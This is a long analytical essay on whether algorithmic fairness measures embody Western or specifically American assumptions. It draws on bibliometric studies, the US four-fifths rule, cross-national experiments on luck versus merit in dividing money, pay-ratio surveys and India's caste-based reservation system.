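Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, classified 692 publications on AI bias. First authors in the United States wrote 48.7 percent of them. The American share was 58.3 percent in general work on fairness, which supplies definitions and methods to fields such as medicine. Britain came next in that category with 8.8 percent, while China had 1.3 percent. Indian first authors wrote 20 of all 692 publications.

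In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) looked at where the people in the data came from, rather than the authors. They reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries. Of those 128, 84 percent used only data about people from Western countries, and 63 percent used only data about people from the United States. The researchers defined "Western" using the political scientist Samuel Huntington's grouping of countries by history, religion and language. Japan and South Korea count as non-Western in that grouping, so the Western category does not include all rich democracies.

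Septiandri and colleagues also report that Americans made up 93.6 percent of all participants, but they counted the people in a dataset again for each paper that used it. The 1,000 people in a German credit dataset, for example, became 13,000 because 13 papers used it. The researchers counted this way deliberately, to show how much the field depends on a few familiar datasets.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, collected 44 datasets for fairness research and found that nearly 60 percent came from the United States. To test whether the choice of data matters, they ran seven methods for reducing unfairness, plus an unmodified baseline, five times each on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, producing 5,440 models. No method was best on every combination, and the rankings varied considerably. How easily a model could predict the protected attribute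 from the other data was one important influence on all the methods.

That last result gives a reason to worry about exporting methods. Sambasivan and colleagues observe that past segregation left Western postcodes fairly uniform, whereas an Indian postcode may contain a slum next to expensive houses. A postcode may therefore reveal less about group membership in Mumbai than in Chicago, and a method that performs well on Chicago's data might perform differently on Mumbai's. However, Simson and colleagues did not compare countries, so their experiment shows only that results vary between datasets. Shrestha and colleagues also suggest that methods from so few places may not work everywhere, but a count of authors cannot establish this.

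The counts are convincing evidence that the field is concentrated mostly in one country. They are little help in determining which principles of distribution researchers use, since an American researcher can test a principle of need on American data.

### Race, gender and other categories

The complaint about categories has good support. According to *Empire Amplifier* (2026), researchers most often examine race through US categories, and the great majority of algorithm audits took place in the United States or Western Europe. Sambasivan and colleagues write that race and gender dominate fairness research much as they dominate American public debate, while researchers have largely ignored bias against Adivasis and against Dalits, whom the caste system places below every caste. Measurement tools can also be parochial. Researchers often check face-recognition systems with the Fitzpatrick scale,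 which sorts skin into types and was originally designed to classify sensitivity to ultraviolet light. In India, skin tone corresponds less closely to social group than it does to race in the West.

None of this affects the formulas. The selection-rate ratio is calculated the same way whether groups A and B are castes, religions or speakers of two languages. If American categories were the only problem, an auditor could fix it by choosing different groups.

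Sambasivan and colleagues reply that replacing race with caste is harder than it looks. Auditors in the United States can infer group membership from large public datasets of names, but India has no equivalent. Its government often does not publish figures on employment or education by caste or religion. Indirect signs of group membership also mean different things in different places. A motorbike suggests wealth in an Indian village but is only a nuisance in Mumbai. Members of the Hijra community, who are transgender or intersex, may live together in one housing unit, and a model designed for family households can misclassify them as fraudsters. An auditor therefore has to do new research on how caste appears in the data, and may find that nobody has collected the information needed.

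### The four-fifths rule

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Ogletree, a US law firm, explains that disparate treatment is intentional, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending any harm.

Four US government agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Auditors of AI systems take their 0.8 threshold for the ratio of selection rates from this rule.

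*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) reviews 58 critiques of fairness research and reports that many of the field's benchmarks took their names from US anti-discrimination law. It also draws on Hutchinson and Mitchell's history of American debates about educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers in those debates formally defined fairness for groups and realised that some of the definitions were incompatible, decades before the debate over COMPAS.

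Auditors who borrowed the 0.8 threshold often left out the legal process around it. In US law, an employer can still defend a selection procedure whose ratio is below 0.8. Ogletree describes the guidelines as a framework that tells employers how to defend a procedure with an adverse impact, by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Suppose the training course were a job. The twelve-place version with perfect prediction admits only people who would finish, yet its ratio of 0.75 fails the rule. An employer in that position would have a strong defence, but an auditor who treats 0.8 as a pass mark would not take it into account.

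In small groups, the four-fifths rule can also require exact parity. On the ten-place course, the top-ten rule gives 8 places to group A and 2 to group B, and the ratio of their selection rates is 0.375. Moving one place to group B raises the ratio to about 0.64, which still fails. At 6 and 4 the ratio is exactly 1, and at 5 and 5 it drops to about 0.67 because group B now has the higher selection rate, so 6 and 4 is the only split that passes.

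The rule now faces a serious challenge in the United States, where it originated. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. At the end of July, the government removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies that had adopted the guidelines, had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review.

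Some American states are moving in the opposite direction. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have recently written liability for disparate impact into state law, and some have formally adopted the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for disparate impact because liability does not depend on the guidelines.

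The rule is clearly American in origin, but "Western" is a misleading label because Americans still disagree about it. A regulator elsewhere who adopts 0.8 as a neutral standard is taking one side of that disagreement.

### Western principles, or a narrow selection of them

Sambasivan and colleagues connect fairness research with egalitarianism, consequentialism (the view that an action's results determine whether it is right) and Rawls's theory of justice. They trace all three to the Enlightenment, and contrast Rawls with B. R. Ambedkar, the leader of India's anti-caste movement. According to Weinberg's survey, the philosopher Reuben Binns describes "fairness" in machine learning as a placeholder for a range of egalitarian ideas.

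This is evidence about where researchers found their principles. To show that the principles are distinctively Western, critics would also have to show that other traditions lack or reject them. Sambasivan and colleagues themselves observe that concern for justice has a long history in both West and East, naming Confucius and the ancient Indian political thinker Chanakya alongside Aristotle.

The obvious objection to calling these assumptions Western is that the common measures leave out most of Western thought about justice, which includes need, priority and strict equality as well as desert. The agency that put poor applicants first followed a principle that many Western philosophers would defend, yet its selection-rate ratio was only about 0.09. That ratio can hardly express the Western view of justice, so the assumptions behind it seem better described as narrow than as Western.

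The history of the measures supports this. Many of the critics in Weinberg's survey are Western scholars, and some of the disputes she describes took place entirely within the United States, with Westerners on both sides. When civil rights and feminist activists attacked the way American insurers sorted customers by risk, the insurers answered that fairness was a technical matter of accurate prediction. According to the historian Rodrigo Ochigame, whom Weinberg follows, this answer shifted the debate away from whether insurers should classify people by risk at all.

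Western philosophers also disagree about whether justice is mainly about distribution. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, contrasts Rawls, who asks how institutions distribute benefits and burdens, with critics who ask whether people relate to one another as equals. It also discusses the American philosopher Iris Marion Young's argument that standards of merit are never neutral. For example, an employer's definition of a "good employee" includes views about how people should behave. The same could be true of the training course, since finishing it may depend on attending at hours that suit people without children. Young's objection applies to every measure that relies on qualification.

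Critics can reply that the narrowness needs an explanation, and that researchers took from Western thought the ideas that fitted their data and American lawsuits and courts. The selection would then reflect one country's concerns even if the tradition is much broader. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim to a version of the one about the legal model, that American institutions determined which principles became formulas.

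### Fairness and other moral values

A critic might accept that every society has some idea of fairness but still find it odd to judge AI mainly by fairness. Sambasivan and colleagues suggest that treating fairness as the default moral standard itself reflects a particular culture. Other societies may care more about purity or repairing harm.

*Beyond Fairness* (Wenzel, Kaufman and Dabbish, 2023) develops this argument with Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides moral judgement into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, to which some psychologists add liberty. Wenzel and colleagues think that researchers rely too heavily on fairness and neglect the other foundations. Their best example comes from earlier work on voice assistants, which found that equal error rates can still affect users' mental health differently by race. Such an assistant would pass a test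 of fairness but might fail one based on care. They also cite a critique of biometric systems, where concern with fairness may have displaced concern with liberty. For example, an auditor who checks only whether face recognition is equally accurate for everyone may never ask whether the police should be using it.

Wenzel and colleagues offer three explanations for the dominance of fairness: the West values it highly; much early work concerned risk scores for courts, where fairness is a natural aim; and fairness is easier to turn into an equation than loyalty or sanctity. Only the first is about Western values; equal error rates, for example, are as convenient for an engineer in Bangalore as for one in California.

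Moral psychology also complicates the claim that these assumptions are "Western". Moral Foundations Theory is best known for explaining disagreements between American liberals and conservatives by the greater weight conservatives give to loyalty, authority and sanctity. If that explanation is right, judging AI by fairness alone neglects values that many Americans hold. Wenzel and colleagues concede that many non-Western cultures value fairness, though often alongside other virtues. They also stress that the theory describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should. For example, widespread respect for authority in a country does not make it right for a bank there to lend more readily to obedient people.

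Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) apply the critique to software engineering in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* A software test needs an "oracle", a rule for deciding whether a program's output is correct. They argue that testers' rules for fairness rely on Western notions of equity and harm and on Western demographic categories. They give the example of a rule requiring full transparency, which could conflict with a community's wish to keep some of its knowledge private. They also object that testers often use the majority group's results as the benchmark, so that any difference looks like a defect. They recommend datasets made for particular countries and tests that allow more than one defensible answer, and they want communities to be able to refuse an AI system altogether.

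This position paper reports no experiment, so it describes plausible ways in which cultural assumptions could affect a test but does not estimate how often they do. The obvious experiment would be to test the same system under two sets of rules, one written by a community outside the West, and see whether the verdict changes.

The main evidence against the claim that fairness is a distinctively Western concern comes from a review for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020) examined 116 sets of AI principles and similar documents from governments, companies, universities and charities. Justice and fairness appeared in 97 of them. Mentions of these principles and of privacy varied least between the council's members, its observer countries and the rest of the world. If only Westerners cared about fairness,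 documents from elsewhere would probably mention it much less.

The review's method makes this evidence weaker than it sounds. The researchers counted a theme as present if a document contained a single matching term, and the list for justice and fairness included "consistency", "diversity" and "access". They searched only in European languages. American organisations produced about 30 of the 38 documents from observer countries. The review lists only eleven documents from named countries that are neither members nor observers, including three from China, two from India and two from Australia and New Zealand. It does not list any African or South American country individually.

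The documents also differed on what fairness requires. Some called for diverse training data, some for a right to challenge decisions, and others for fair access to the benefits of AI. The same word can refer to very different principles. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), for example, calls fairness universal but acknowledges that its interpretation varies between societies.

Two other results from the review complicate the claim that the West is preoccupied with fairness. Transparency appeared in more documents than justice and fairness did. Solidarity appeared in only ten documents. That fits the worry that some values receive too little attention, but documents from the council's members, which are mostly European, emphasised solidarity more than documents from the rest of the world did.

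### Origin and validity

Even if all four claims were true, an idea's origin would not settle whether it is valid. Europeans do arithmetic with numerals that came from India, and that origin does not make their arithmetic less reliable. The point also matters morally, because people at the bottom of a local hierarchy may have the most to gain from a standard that comes from abroad, and those at the top have an obvious motive for calling it foreign.

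Sambasivan and colleagues can accept this, because their strongest argument is that fairness scores, unlike the numerals from India, depend on social conditions to have an effect. In the United States, evidence that face recognition worked badly for some groups led to bans and moratoria. By their account, this depended on decades of research into how to identify the relevant groups, public data, companies that responded to complaints, officials who understood technology, and an active press. A bad score had consequences because people were in a position to act on it. Where they are not, a developer can publish a good score as "window dressing", and a bad one may change nothing.

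Where an assumption comes from can also be a reason for caution. If a company has tested a drug only on men, doctors do not conclude that it fails in women, but they want it tested on women before they prescribe it widely. Fairness research is concentrated in the United States, which justifies a similar demand that its assumptions be tested elsewhere before people apply them widely. Sambasivan and colleagues call for global approaches to fairness that respond to local needs, and accept that some principles will hold only in particular contexts. They do not suggest giving up on common standards, and the concentration of research does not justify doing so.

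The claim about the legal model holds up best against these objections, provided that "American" replaces "Western". Critics can date the 0.8 threshold and name the agencies that adopted it. The objection about origins is also weakest here, because no theory of justice gives a reason to choose 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9. The threshold's authority comes from the law it was adopted to enforce, so a country without that law needs its own reason to use it. The claim about categories is almost as well documented, though better data could fix much of the problem. The claim that fairness owes its dominance to Western values is harder to establish, because courts and mathematical convenience also contributed.

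The claim about distribution principles is the weakest of the four and matters most to the critics' argument. Establishing it would require evidence that people outside the West share goods on different principles, which neither the history of the measures nor the nationality of their inventors can provide.

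## How people in different societies divide goods

If the principles behind the common measures are distinctively Western, people elsewhere should share goods differently. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026, tested this by giving more than 65,000 people in 60 countries the same decision about real money. It found a difference between the West and much of the rest of the world. People in China and India were unusually willing to let one person keep everything, which doesn't fit the association of the West with individualism and other societies with sharing.

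### One payment and two workers

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in an early presentation of *Fairness Across the World*, describe an experiment they ran as part of the 2018 Gallup World Poll. The samples were representative and included at least 1,000 people per country, with 3,000 in India and over 3,600 in China. Each participant decided the pay of two real workers who had done a job through an online marketplace. One worker started with $6 and the other with nothing. The participant could leave the payments at $6 and $0, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Participants had no money of their own at stake, so they had no selfish reason to prefer any option.

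The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three versions:

- Luck: a lottery had decided which worker earned the money.
- Merit: the more productive worker had earned it.
- Costly redistribution: a lottery had decided, but half of any money the participant moved disappeared, so the alternatives to 6 and 0 were 3.60 and 1.20, or 2 each.

Since chance determined who saw which version, a difference between the groups' average choices must come from the versions and not from the kinds of people in each group. The researchers measured the inequality a participant chose by dividing the gap between the two payments, x and y, by their sum:

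e = |x − y| / (x + y)

With two people, this equals the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. It is 1 if one worker keeps everything, 0.5 if one gets 4.50 and the other 1.50, and 0 if both get the same amount.

Across all countries, participants in the merit group chose divisions with a Gini coefficient 0.259 higher than participants in the luck group did. Making redistribution costly raised the coefficient by only 0.050. People therefore cared much more about the source of the inequality than about the money lost by correcting it.

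The experiment could separate these influences because everyone judged the same two payments and knew exactly what had caused the gap. An ordinary opinion survey could not have done so. A Norwegian and an American who both call income differences "too large" are thinking of very different countries, and they may also disagree about why some people are rich.

### How the three views are inferred

The researchers sort people into three views of fairness. Egalitarians accept neither inequality due to luck nor inequality due to performance, meritocrats accept only the second, and libertarians accept both. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, express the views as formulas. Suppose two workers produce amounts a₁ and a₂, and are paid prices p₁ and p₂ per unit that neither can control. If X is their total earnings, the fair income for the first worker is

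X / 2 (egalitarian)

X × a₁ / (a₁ + a₂) (meritocratic)

X × a₁p₁ / (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂) (libertarian)

Suppose the first worker makes four units priced at 1 each and the second makes two units priced at 4 each. They earn 4 and 8, or 12 together. An egalitarian would pay them 6 each. A meritocrat would pay 8 to the first worker, who made twice as many units, and 4 to the second. A libertarian would leave the earnings at 4 and 8.

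Each participant in the global study saw only one version, so nobody's choice reveals their view with certainty. Someone in the merit group who lets the more productive worker keep the money could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. The researchers can still estimate the share of each view in a country by comparing the groups:

- egalitarians: the share of the merit group who equalise the payments
- libertarians: the share of the luck group who accept the inequality
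- meritocrats: the share of the merit group who accept the inequality, minus the share of the luck group who accept it

If 75 of 100 people accept the inequality in the merit group and 30 of 100 accept it in the luck group, the estimate is 25 percent egalitarians, 30 percent libertarians and 45 percent meritocrats (75 minus 30). The subtraction assumes that nobody would accept inequality from a lottery but reject it from better work. Anyone who did would be counted as both an egalitarian and a libertarian, and the estimate for meritocrats would be too low.

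Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used an earlier version of this method in the United States and Norway and found that Americans accepted significantly more inequality. The United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians, but the share of meritocrats was very similar in the two countries. This contradicts the common belief that Americans accept more inequality because they believe more strongly in merit.

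### Differences between countries

According to Almås and colleagues, the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world, and people in different countries disagree mainly about whether inequality caused by luck is fair. They had reported in 2022 that meritocrats were a fairly small share of people in China, India and many low- and middle-income countries. People outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality from luck than people inside it, but less inequality from merit.

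The 2020 presentation ranks the 60 countries by their average choices. In the first two columns of the table below, rank 1 means the least inequality accepted. In the last column, it means the smallest difference between choices when luck had decided and when merit had. The ranks come from draft results, so small differences between them mean little.

| | Inequality accepted from luck | Inequality accepted from merit | Difference merit made |
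|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Tanzania | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

India, China and Vietnam (ranked 59th) are at the far end of the first column because their participants were the most willing in the world to let a lottery winner keep the money. AlphaGalileo's press release *Luck or merit?* states that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that the libertarian view was most common in the two countries.

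"Non-Western" is a poor guide to how people share. In neighbouring Bangladesh and India, people accepted about as much inequality from luck as from merit. But Bangladeshis accepted less inequality from merit than people in any other country, while Indians were near the middle. Tanzanians were also among the most willing to share when one worker had performed better. A critic who wants to replace Western merit with the principle that "other societies" hold would have to choose between nearly opposite principles.

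"Western" is also an imprecise description of meritocracy. Tungodden calls meritocracy a Western idea and not a global one, but merit made more difference in Egypt, Jordan and Turkey than in the United States, and more in Japan and South Korea than in Germany. Richer countries tend to have a larger share of meritocrats. Almås and colleagues found a correlation of 0.619 between that share and the logarithm of national income per person. This is a strong association, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained and doesn't establish the direction of cause. People who live under meritocratic institutions may come to think them fair, or people who already believe in merit may build such institutions.

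People can also share a principle but disagree about policy. A meritocrat will want to tax the rich if he believes they were lucky, but not if he believes they worked harder. Almås and colleagues found that people around the world tend to think luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. In the 2020 results, participants in most countries considered inequality in their own country unfair and largely supported reducing it. The United States was the most striking exception. High acceptance of inequality due to luck in the experiment therefore does not mean that people are content with their own society.

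### What accepting a lottery means in China and India

The word "libertarian" implies a political theory, but a person who leaves a lottery winner's money alone need not hold that theory. Tungodden points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning. A participant who thinks this way may believe the winner was meant to win, and would then have answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. The researchers plan to study whether religious beliefs are associated with these choices.

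Evidence on Chinese attitudes to redistribution is mixed. Science Norway has covered a separate survey that classed as many as 20 percent of Chinese respondents as libertarians, meaning they thought the government should not redistribute income at all. The share in the United States was much smaller. But when another team asked elite students in China and France whether the state is responsible for reducing income gaps, on a scale from 0 to 10, the Chinese average was 7.94 and the French average 7.65. Some people who would not take money from a lottery winner themselves may be happy for the government to do it.

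Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) pose the most serious challenge to the Chinese result in *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?* They found it strange that a country that selected officials by examination for more than a thousand years should be indifferent to merit. By their reading of the global study's graphs, merit raised the Gini that Chinese participants chose by only about 0.02. They suspected that many participants had been reluctant to interfere. Every participant in the global study started from payments of 6 and 0, so anyone who preferred to change nothing would look like a supporter of extreme inequality, whichever group they were in.

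To test this, the researchers asked 337 students at elite universities in China and 233 in France to divide 12 pieces of money between the winner and the loser of a task. Half the students started from a split of 12 and 0, and the other half from 7 and 5. Starting from 7 and 5, a student who really wants high inequality should make the split more unequal, while one who dislikes interfering should leave it alone. The researchers later hired workers and paid them according to the students' choices.

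The loser received these amounts on average:

| | Started from 12 and 0 | Started from 7 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| French students, luck | 4.05 | 5.38 |
| French students, merit | 3.62 | 4.75 |
| Chinese students, luck | 3.49 | 4.67 |
| Chinese students, merit | 3.35 | 4.58 |

The starting split mattered more than the difference between luck and merit, even for the French students. Chinese students left the split unchanged in 34 percent of their decisions and French students in 16 percent. Very few students in either country actively chose the most unequal split. In the luck scenario, about 3 percent of students who started from 7 and 5 changed the split to 12 and 0, while about 21 percent of those who started from 12 and 0 kept it.

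When the researchers excluded decisions that left the split unchanged, Chinese students did distinguish luck from merit. They gave the loser 0.39 fewer pieces when merit had decided the outcome than when luck had, compared with 0.12 fewer in the full sample. The French figures were 0.83 and 0.52. This suggests that reluctance to change the split had hidden some Chinese students' preference for rewarding merit, although the Chinese difference was still less than half the French one.

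Students who change the split are not a random sample. They include the people who disliked it most, and if interfering is harder for Chinese students, those who do it may be especially dissatisfied. Belguise and colleagues therefore warn against using the reduced samples to compare the two countries' commitment to merit. Some real difference may also remain, since among students who changed the 7 and 5 split in the luck scenario, the Chinese gave the loser about 1.3 fewer pieces than the French, who mostly chose an equal split.

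The researchers think this reluctance reflects a weak sense of political agency, meaning that some students did not feel entitled to make decisions about other people's money. Indifference is a poor explanation, because students who left the split alone were no less attentive than the others and were less likely to leave it alone when it was very unequal. Family background is a better explanation. Chinese students whose parents owned a small business were about 20 percentage points less likely to keep the initial split than those whose parents worked in agriculture.

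How far this undermines the global result depends on the country. The study gives reason to doubt that the Chinese choices reflect a considered belief that winners should keep everything, though it tested elite students, while the global sample was representative. Belguise and colleagues did not test anyone in India, where merit made even less difference than in China. A similar experiment there, with two starting points, would help to show whether Indians accept inequality caused by luck or avoid interfering.

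The same warning applies to research that asks people to judge AI systems. A participant who is shown a model's ranking and asked whether to change it starts from an existing allocation. If participants in one country are more reluctant to interfere, they will seem to approve of the model.

### Unequal opportunities

Belguise and colleagues also included contests in which workers had unequal chances to perform well, because of tutoring in one and an obstacle in another. Most real selection is closer to these scenarios than to a pure lottery or a pure test of merit.

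Students in both countries gave the loser more in these unequal contests than after a lottery. The researchers wrote that respondents seemed to think that "a rigged race is worse than no race". When the winner started with 12 pieces and the loser with none, Chinese students gave the loser an average of 3.49 pieces after the lottery, 3.95 in the tutoring scenario and 4.19 in the obstacle scenario. The French averages were 4.05, 4.62 and 5.45.

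The finding is relevant to the training course. Someone who sees the model's ranking as a fair contest may accept that the top-ten rule gives group A eight places. But if schooling or money gave group A a head start, the course looks more like the tutoring scenario, in which both French and Chinese students wanted to compensate the loser. The common measures would give the same results in both cases.

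Some philosophers suggest that Western meritocrats think people deserve rewards for performing well, while the Chinese tradition values merit because it makes society as a whole better off. Belguise and colleagues tested this theory with another scenario, in which giving the winner more destroyed part of the money. If Chinese students cared mainly about the total, they should have moved more money to the loser than French students did. Instead, they gave the loser less, about 2.5 pieces whichever initial split they started with, compared with 3.70 or 4.12 for French students. The result counts against the theory, at least among students dividing small sums, but it is less decisive because Chinese students were also more likely to keep the initial split.

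### Children and the formation of views

Adults in different countries also disagree about inequality between children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise the rewards of two children who had completed the same task. Norwegians were far more inclined to do so. Tungodden, who also worked on this study, told Science Norway that the Chinese participants accepted inequality due to luck between children as young as five almost as much as between adults. The Norwegians' acceptance of it was close to zero. The experiment is evidence of what adults think is suitable for children, and perhaps of what they teach them, but not of how children themselves share.

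Almås and colleagues summarise sharing experiments with Norwegian children. Most fifth graders were egalitarian, but from the seventh grade onwards the majority were meritocrats, and the oldest pupils resembled Norwegian adults. In a representative sample of 15-year-olds, those from families in the bottom fifth for both income and education were more egalitarian than the rest.

Schooling may be part of the reason. In a randomised trial in the United States, children who attended a full-time pre-school at age three or four were more egalitarian than a control group over two years later. An education programme in Kenya provided some evidence in the other direction, as young women with higher academic achievement became more meritocratic. The participants differed in age and in what they learned, so the two results don't support a general conclusion about education. Still, a few years of schooling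 can shift people's views of fairness, so it is hard to treat those views as a fixed property of a culture.

Economic life also seems to affect how people share. Almås and colleagues cite a study of 15 small-scale societies, in which people in every society departed substantially from purely selfish behaviour. How much they shared depended on institutions, including how much the society traded in markets and how much its members gained by cooperating. Participants' individual characteristics did not predict how much they shared.

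### Disagreement within countries

Comparing national averages can make countries look more united than they are. Bechert and Osberg (2026), in *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, argue that most people almost everywhere hold similar and fairly egalitarian views about pay. They used a 2019 survey that asked 51,582 people in 34 countries what people in various jobs earn and then what they should earn. Each person's "fair pay ratio" is the amount they said the chairman of a large national company should earn, divided by the amount they said an unskilled factory worker should earn.

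Only 4.9 percent of the variation in these ratios was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country, and most of that came from the fifth of each population that favoured the largest gaps. The next table shows each country's median ratio and the ratios given by people who favoured larger gaps.

| | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
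| Philippines | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| United States | 6.3 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| India | 8.0 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| Japan | 8.6 | 20.0 | 37.5 |
| South Africa | 8.9 | 18.3 | 32.9 |
| Taiwan | 16.7 | 48.0 | 142.9 |

Bechert and Osberg call the differences between medians small because actual pay gaps are much larger. In the United States, the heads of listed companies earn about 370 times as much as production workers. Next to that figure, the median American's 6.3 and the median Norwegian's 2.0 look similar.

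A few enormous answers make the share of variation between countries, 4.9 percent, look smaller. The calculation gives great weight to extreme answers, which inflate the variation within countries. In Venezuela, the 99th percentile was a ratio of about 1,700. The median Indian accepted a ratio four times as high as the median Norwegian did. The survey supports the claim that majorities everywhere want much smaller pay gaps than exist now, but it is weaker evidence that they agree on how small the gaps should be.

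The survey also does not contradict the 60-country experiment. Its question concerns two jobs that differ in skill and responsibility, and respondents do not say whether they think the chairman got his job by luck or merit. An Indian participant could let a lottery winner keep six dollars and also think a chairman should earn only eight times as much as a factory worker. Mainland China did not take part in the survey, so the survey cannot confirm or correct the experiment's most extreme result.

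Both studies found that living outside the West does not make people more egalitarian. The median respondent in the Philippines wanted a smaller gap than the median American, but the median respondents in India, Japan, South Africa and Taiwan accepted a larger one. The studies also give a reason to distrust any measure presented as "the Indian view" or "the American view". An auditor who used the median Indian ratio as India's standard would overrule the quarter of Indian respondents who wanted a ratio of 5 or less and the quarter who accepted more than 15.

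### Strangers, relatives and neighbours

All participants in the global experiment made decisions about anonymous workers they would never meet. This makes the countries comparable, but it also removes relationships from the decision, and people in some societies may think about sharing mainly in terms of relationships.

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how far their altruism depends on who the recipient is. Universalists treat strangers much like people close to them, while others favour people they have a connection with. The researchers found that universalism varies with a society's economic, political and religious organisation. In countries with more universalist populations, people also tend to trust a wider circle of others.

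Greater exposure to war can also make people more egalitarian towards members of their own group but not towards outsiders. Almås and colleagues describe experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone that found this effect. A test that used only strangers would have missed it.

Someone's willingness to let one stranger earn six dollars and another nothing is weak evidence of how they would divide land among relatives or water among neighbours. The high acceptance of luck in India and China may or may not extend to those cases.

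In public allocation by AI systems, a clerk or programmer usually does not know the applicants, as in the experiment, but the applicants are fellow citizens and may belong to groups with a long history of conflict. Participants in the 60-country study did not learn the workers' caste, religion or ethnic group, so the results provide very little evidence of what Indians would think fair if the top-ten rule gave eight places to a privileged caste and two to an excluded one.

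### From dividing money to allocating places

The common fairness measures also differ from these experiments in that they concern goods that cannot be divided. A participant in the experiments can split six dollars equally, but an agency with ten training places cannot give twenty applicants half a place each. The closest an egalitarian can come to an equal division is to give every applicant the same chance of getting a place.

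A lottery for the ten places would give each applicant a 50% chance. On average, six places would go to group A and four to group B, which is what demographic parity requires. But about one draw in twelve would give group B two places or fewer, as the top-ten rule does. In those cases, an auditor who computed only the selection-rate ratio could not tell the lottery from the model.

Meritocrats would disagree about the top-ten rule, depending on what they think the ranking reflects. Those who think it reflects performance would accept the eight places for group A and would probably prefer a measure that compares qualified applicants, such as the equal opportunity measure. Those who think group B ranks lower because of the families its members were born into would see the result as bad luck and want to correct it. A libertarian would accept the ranking in both cases, as long as the agency had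 followed a fair procedure.

Suppose a regulator in each country based its standard on the choices people made in the experiment. That would not make the standard just, since people can accept an injustice. Norway's regulator would want to know whether luck or merit had produced the gap between groups A and B. India's regulator would have less reason to ask, or to object to the gap at all. On this evidence, a fairness measure built from majority opinion in India could well be less strict than a Western one, although critics who want such measures to reflect local values usually expect them to become stricter outside the West.

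## Reserved places for excluded castes in India

Indian law does much more to correct inherited inequality than Indians' choices in the 60-country experiment would suggest. Since 1950, India has set aside a share of public jobs and college places for listed groups, a practice called reservation. Aygün and Turhan (2019), in *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*, call it the world's most complex affirmative action programme. Indian judges have had to decide exactly which applicant gets which place, so people already apply this non-Western idea of justice as an algorithm.

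### Caste and graded inequality

Hindu society traditionally has four varnas, or classes, ranked by their supposed purity. Aygün and Turhan (2020), in *Designing Direct Matching Mechanisms for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action*, list them from highest to lowest as Brahmins, Kshatriyas, Vaishyas and Shudras. Dalits, whom others used to call "untouchables", belong to none of the four and rank below them. Hindus are also born into a jati, a much smaller, usually local group, and the word "caste" can mean either. Higher castes traditionally barred Dalits from shared goods and confined them to menial jobs.

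B. R. Ambedkar was born a Dalit and later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. His explanation of why caste survives begins with "graded inequality". In a society with only a high and a low class, the low can unite against the high because none of them gains from the system. Caste has many levels. Shudras may resent Brahmins, but they won't join forces with Dalits because they fear that Dalits would become their equals. Everyone above the lowest level has somebody to look down on, and so has something to lose. A summary in People's Archive of Rural India's *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar (Vol. 3)* lists two other principles he found in the Hindu social order: fixed occupations and fixed class membership.

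The grading of castes matters to an auditor because common fairness measures usually compare two groups at a time. If she puts all disadvantaged castes into one group, a system that selects many Shudras and almost no Dalits could score well. She would need to compare castes at each level of the hierarchy.

### Why equal rules leave caste in place

The penal code the British introduced in India applied to "every person", and its drafters praised equal justice. Ambedkar argues that this did little damage to caste partly because the officials who applied the law came from the higher castes. A policeman could refuse to record a Dalit's complaint or record it falsely. A magistrate could say he did not believe the Dalit witnesses, and a higher court would rarely question his judgement.

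Much of the harm was also legal. A landowner had the right to refuse to employ Dalits, sell them anything or let their cattle cross his field. Ambedkar concludes that "equal opportunity for all" could not mean equal opportunity for Dalits.

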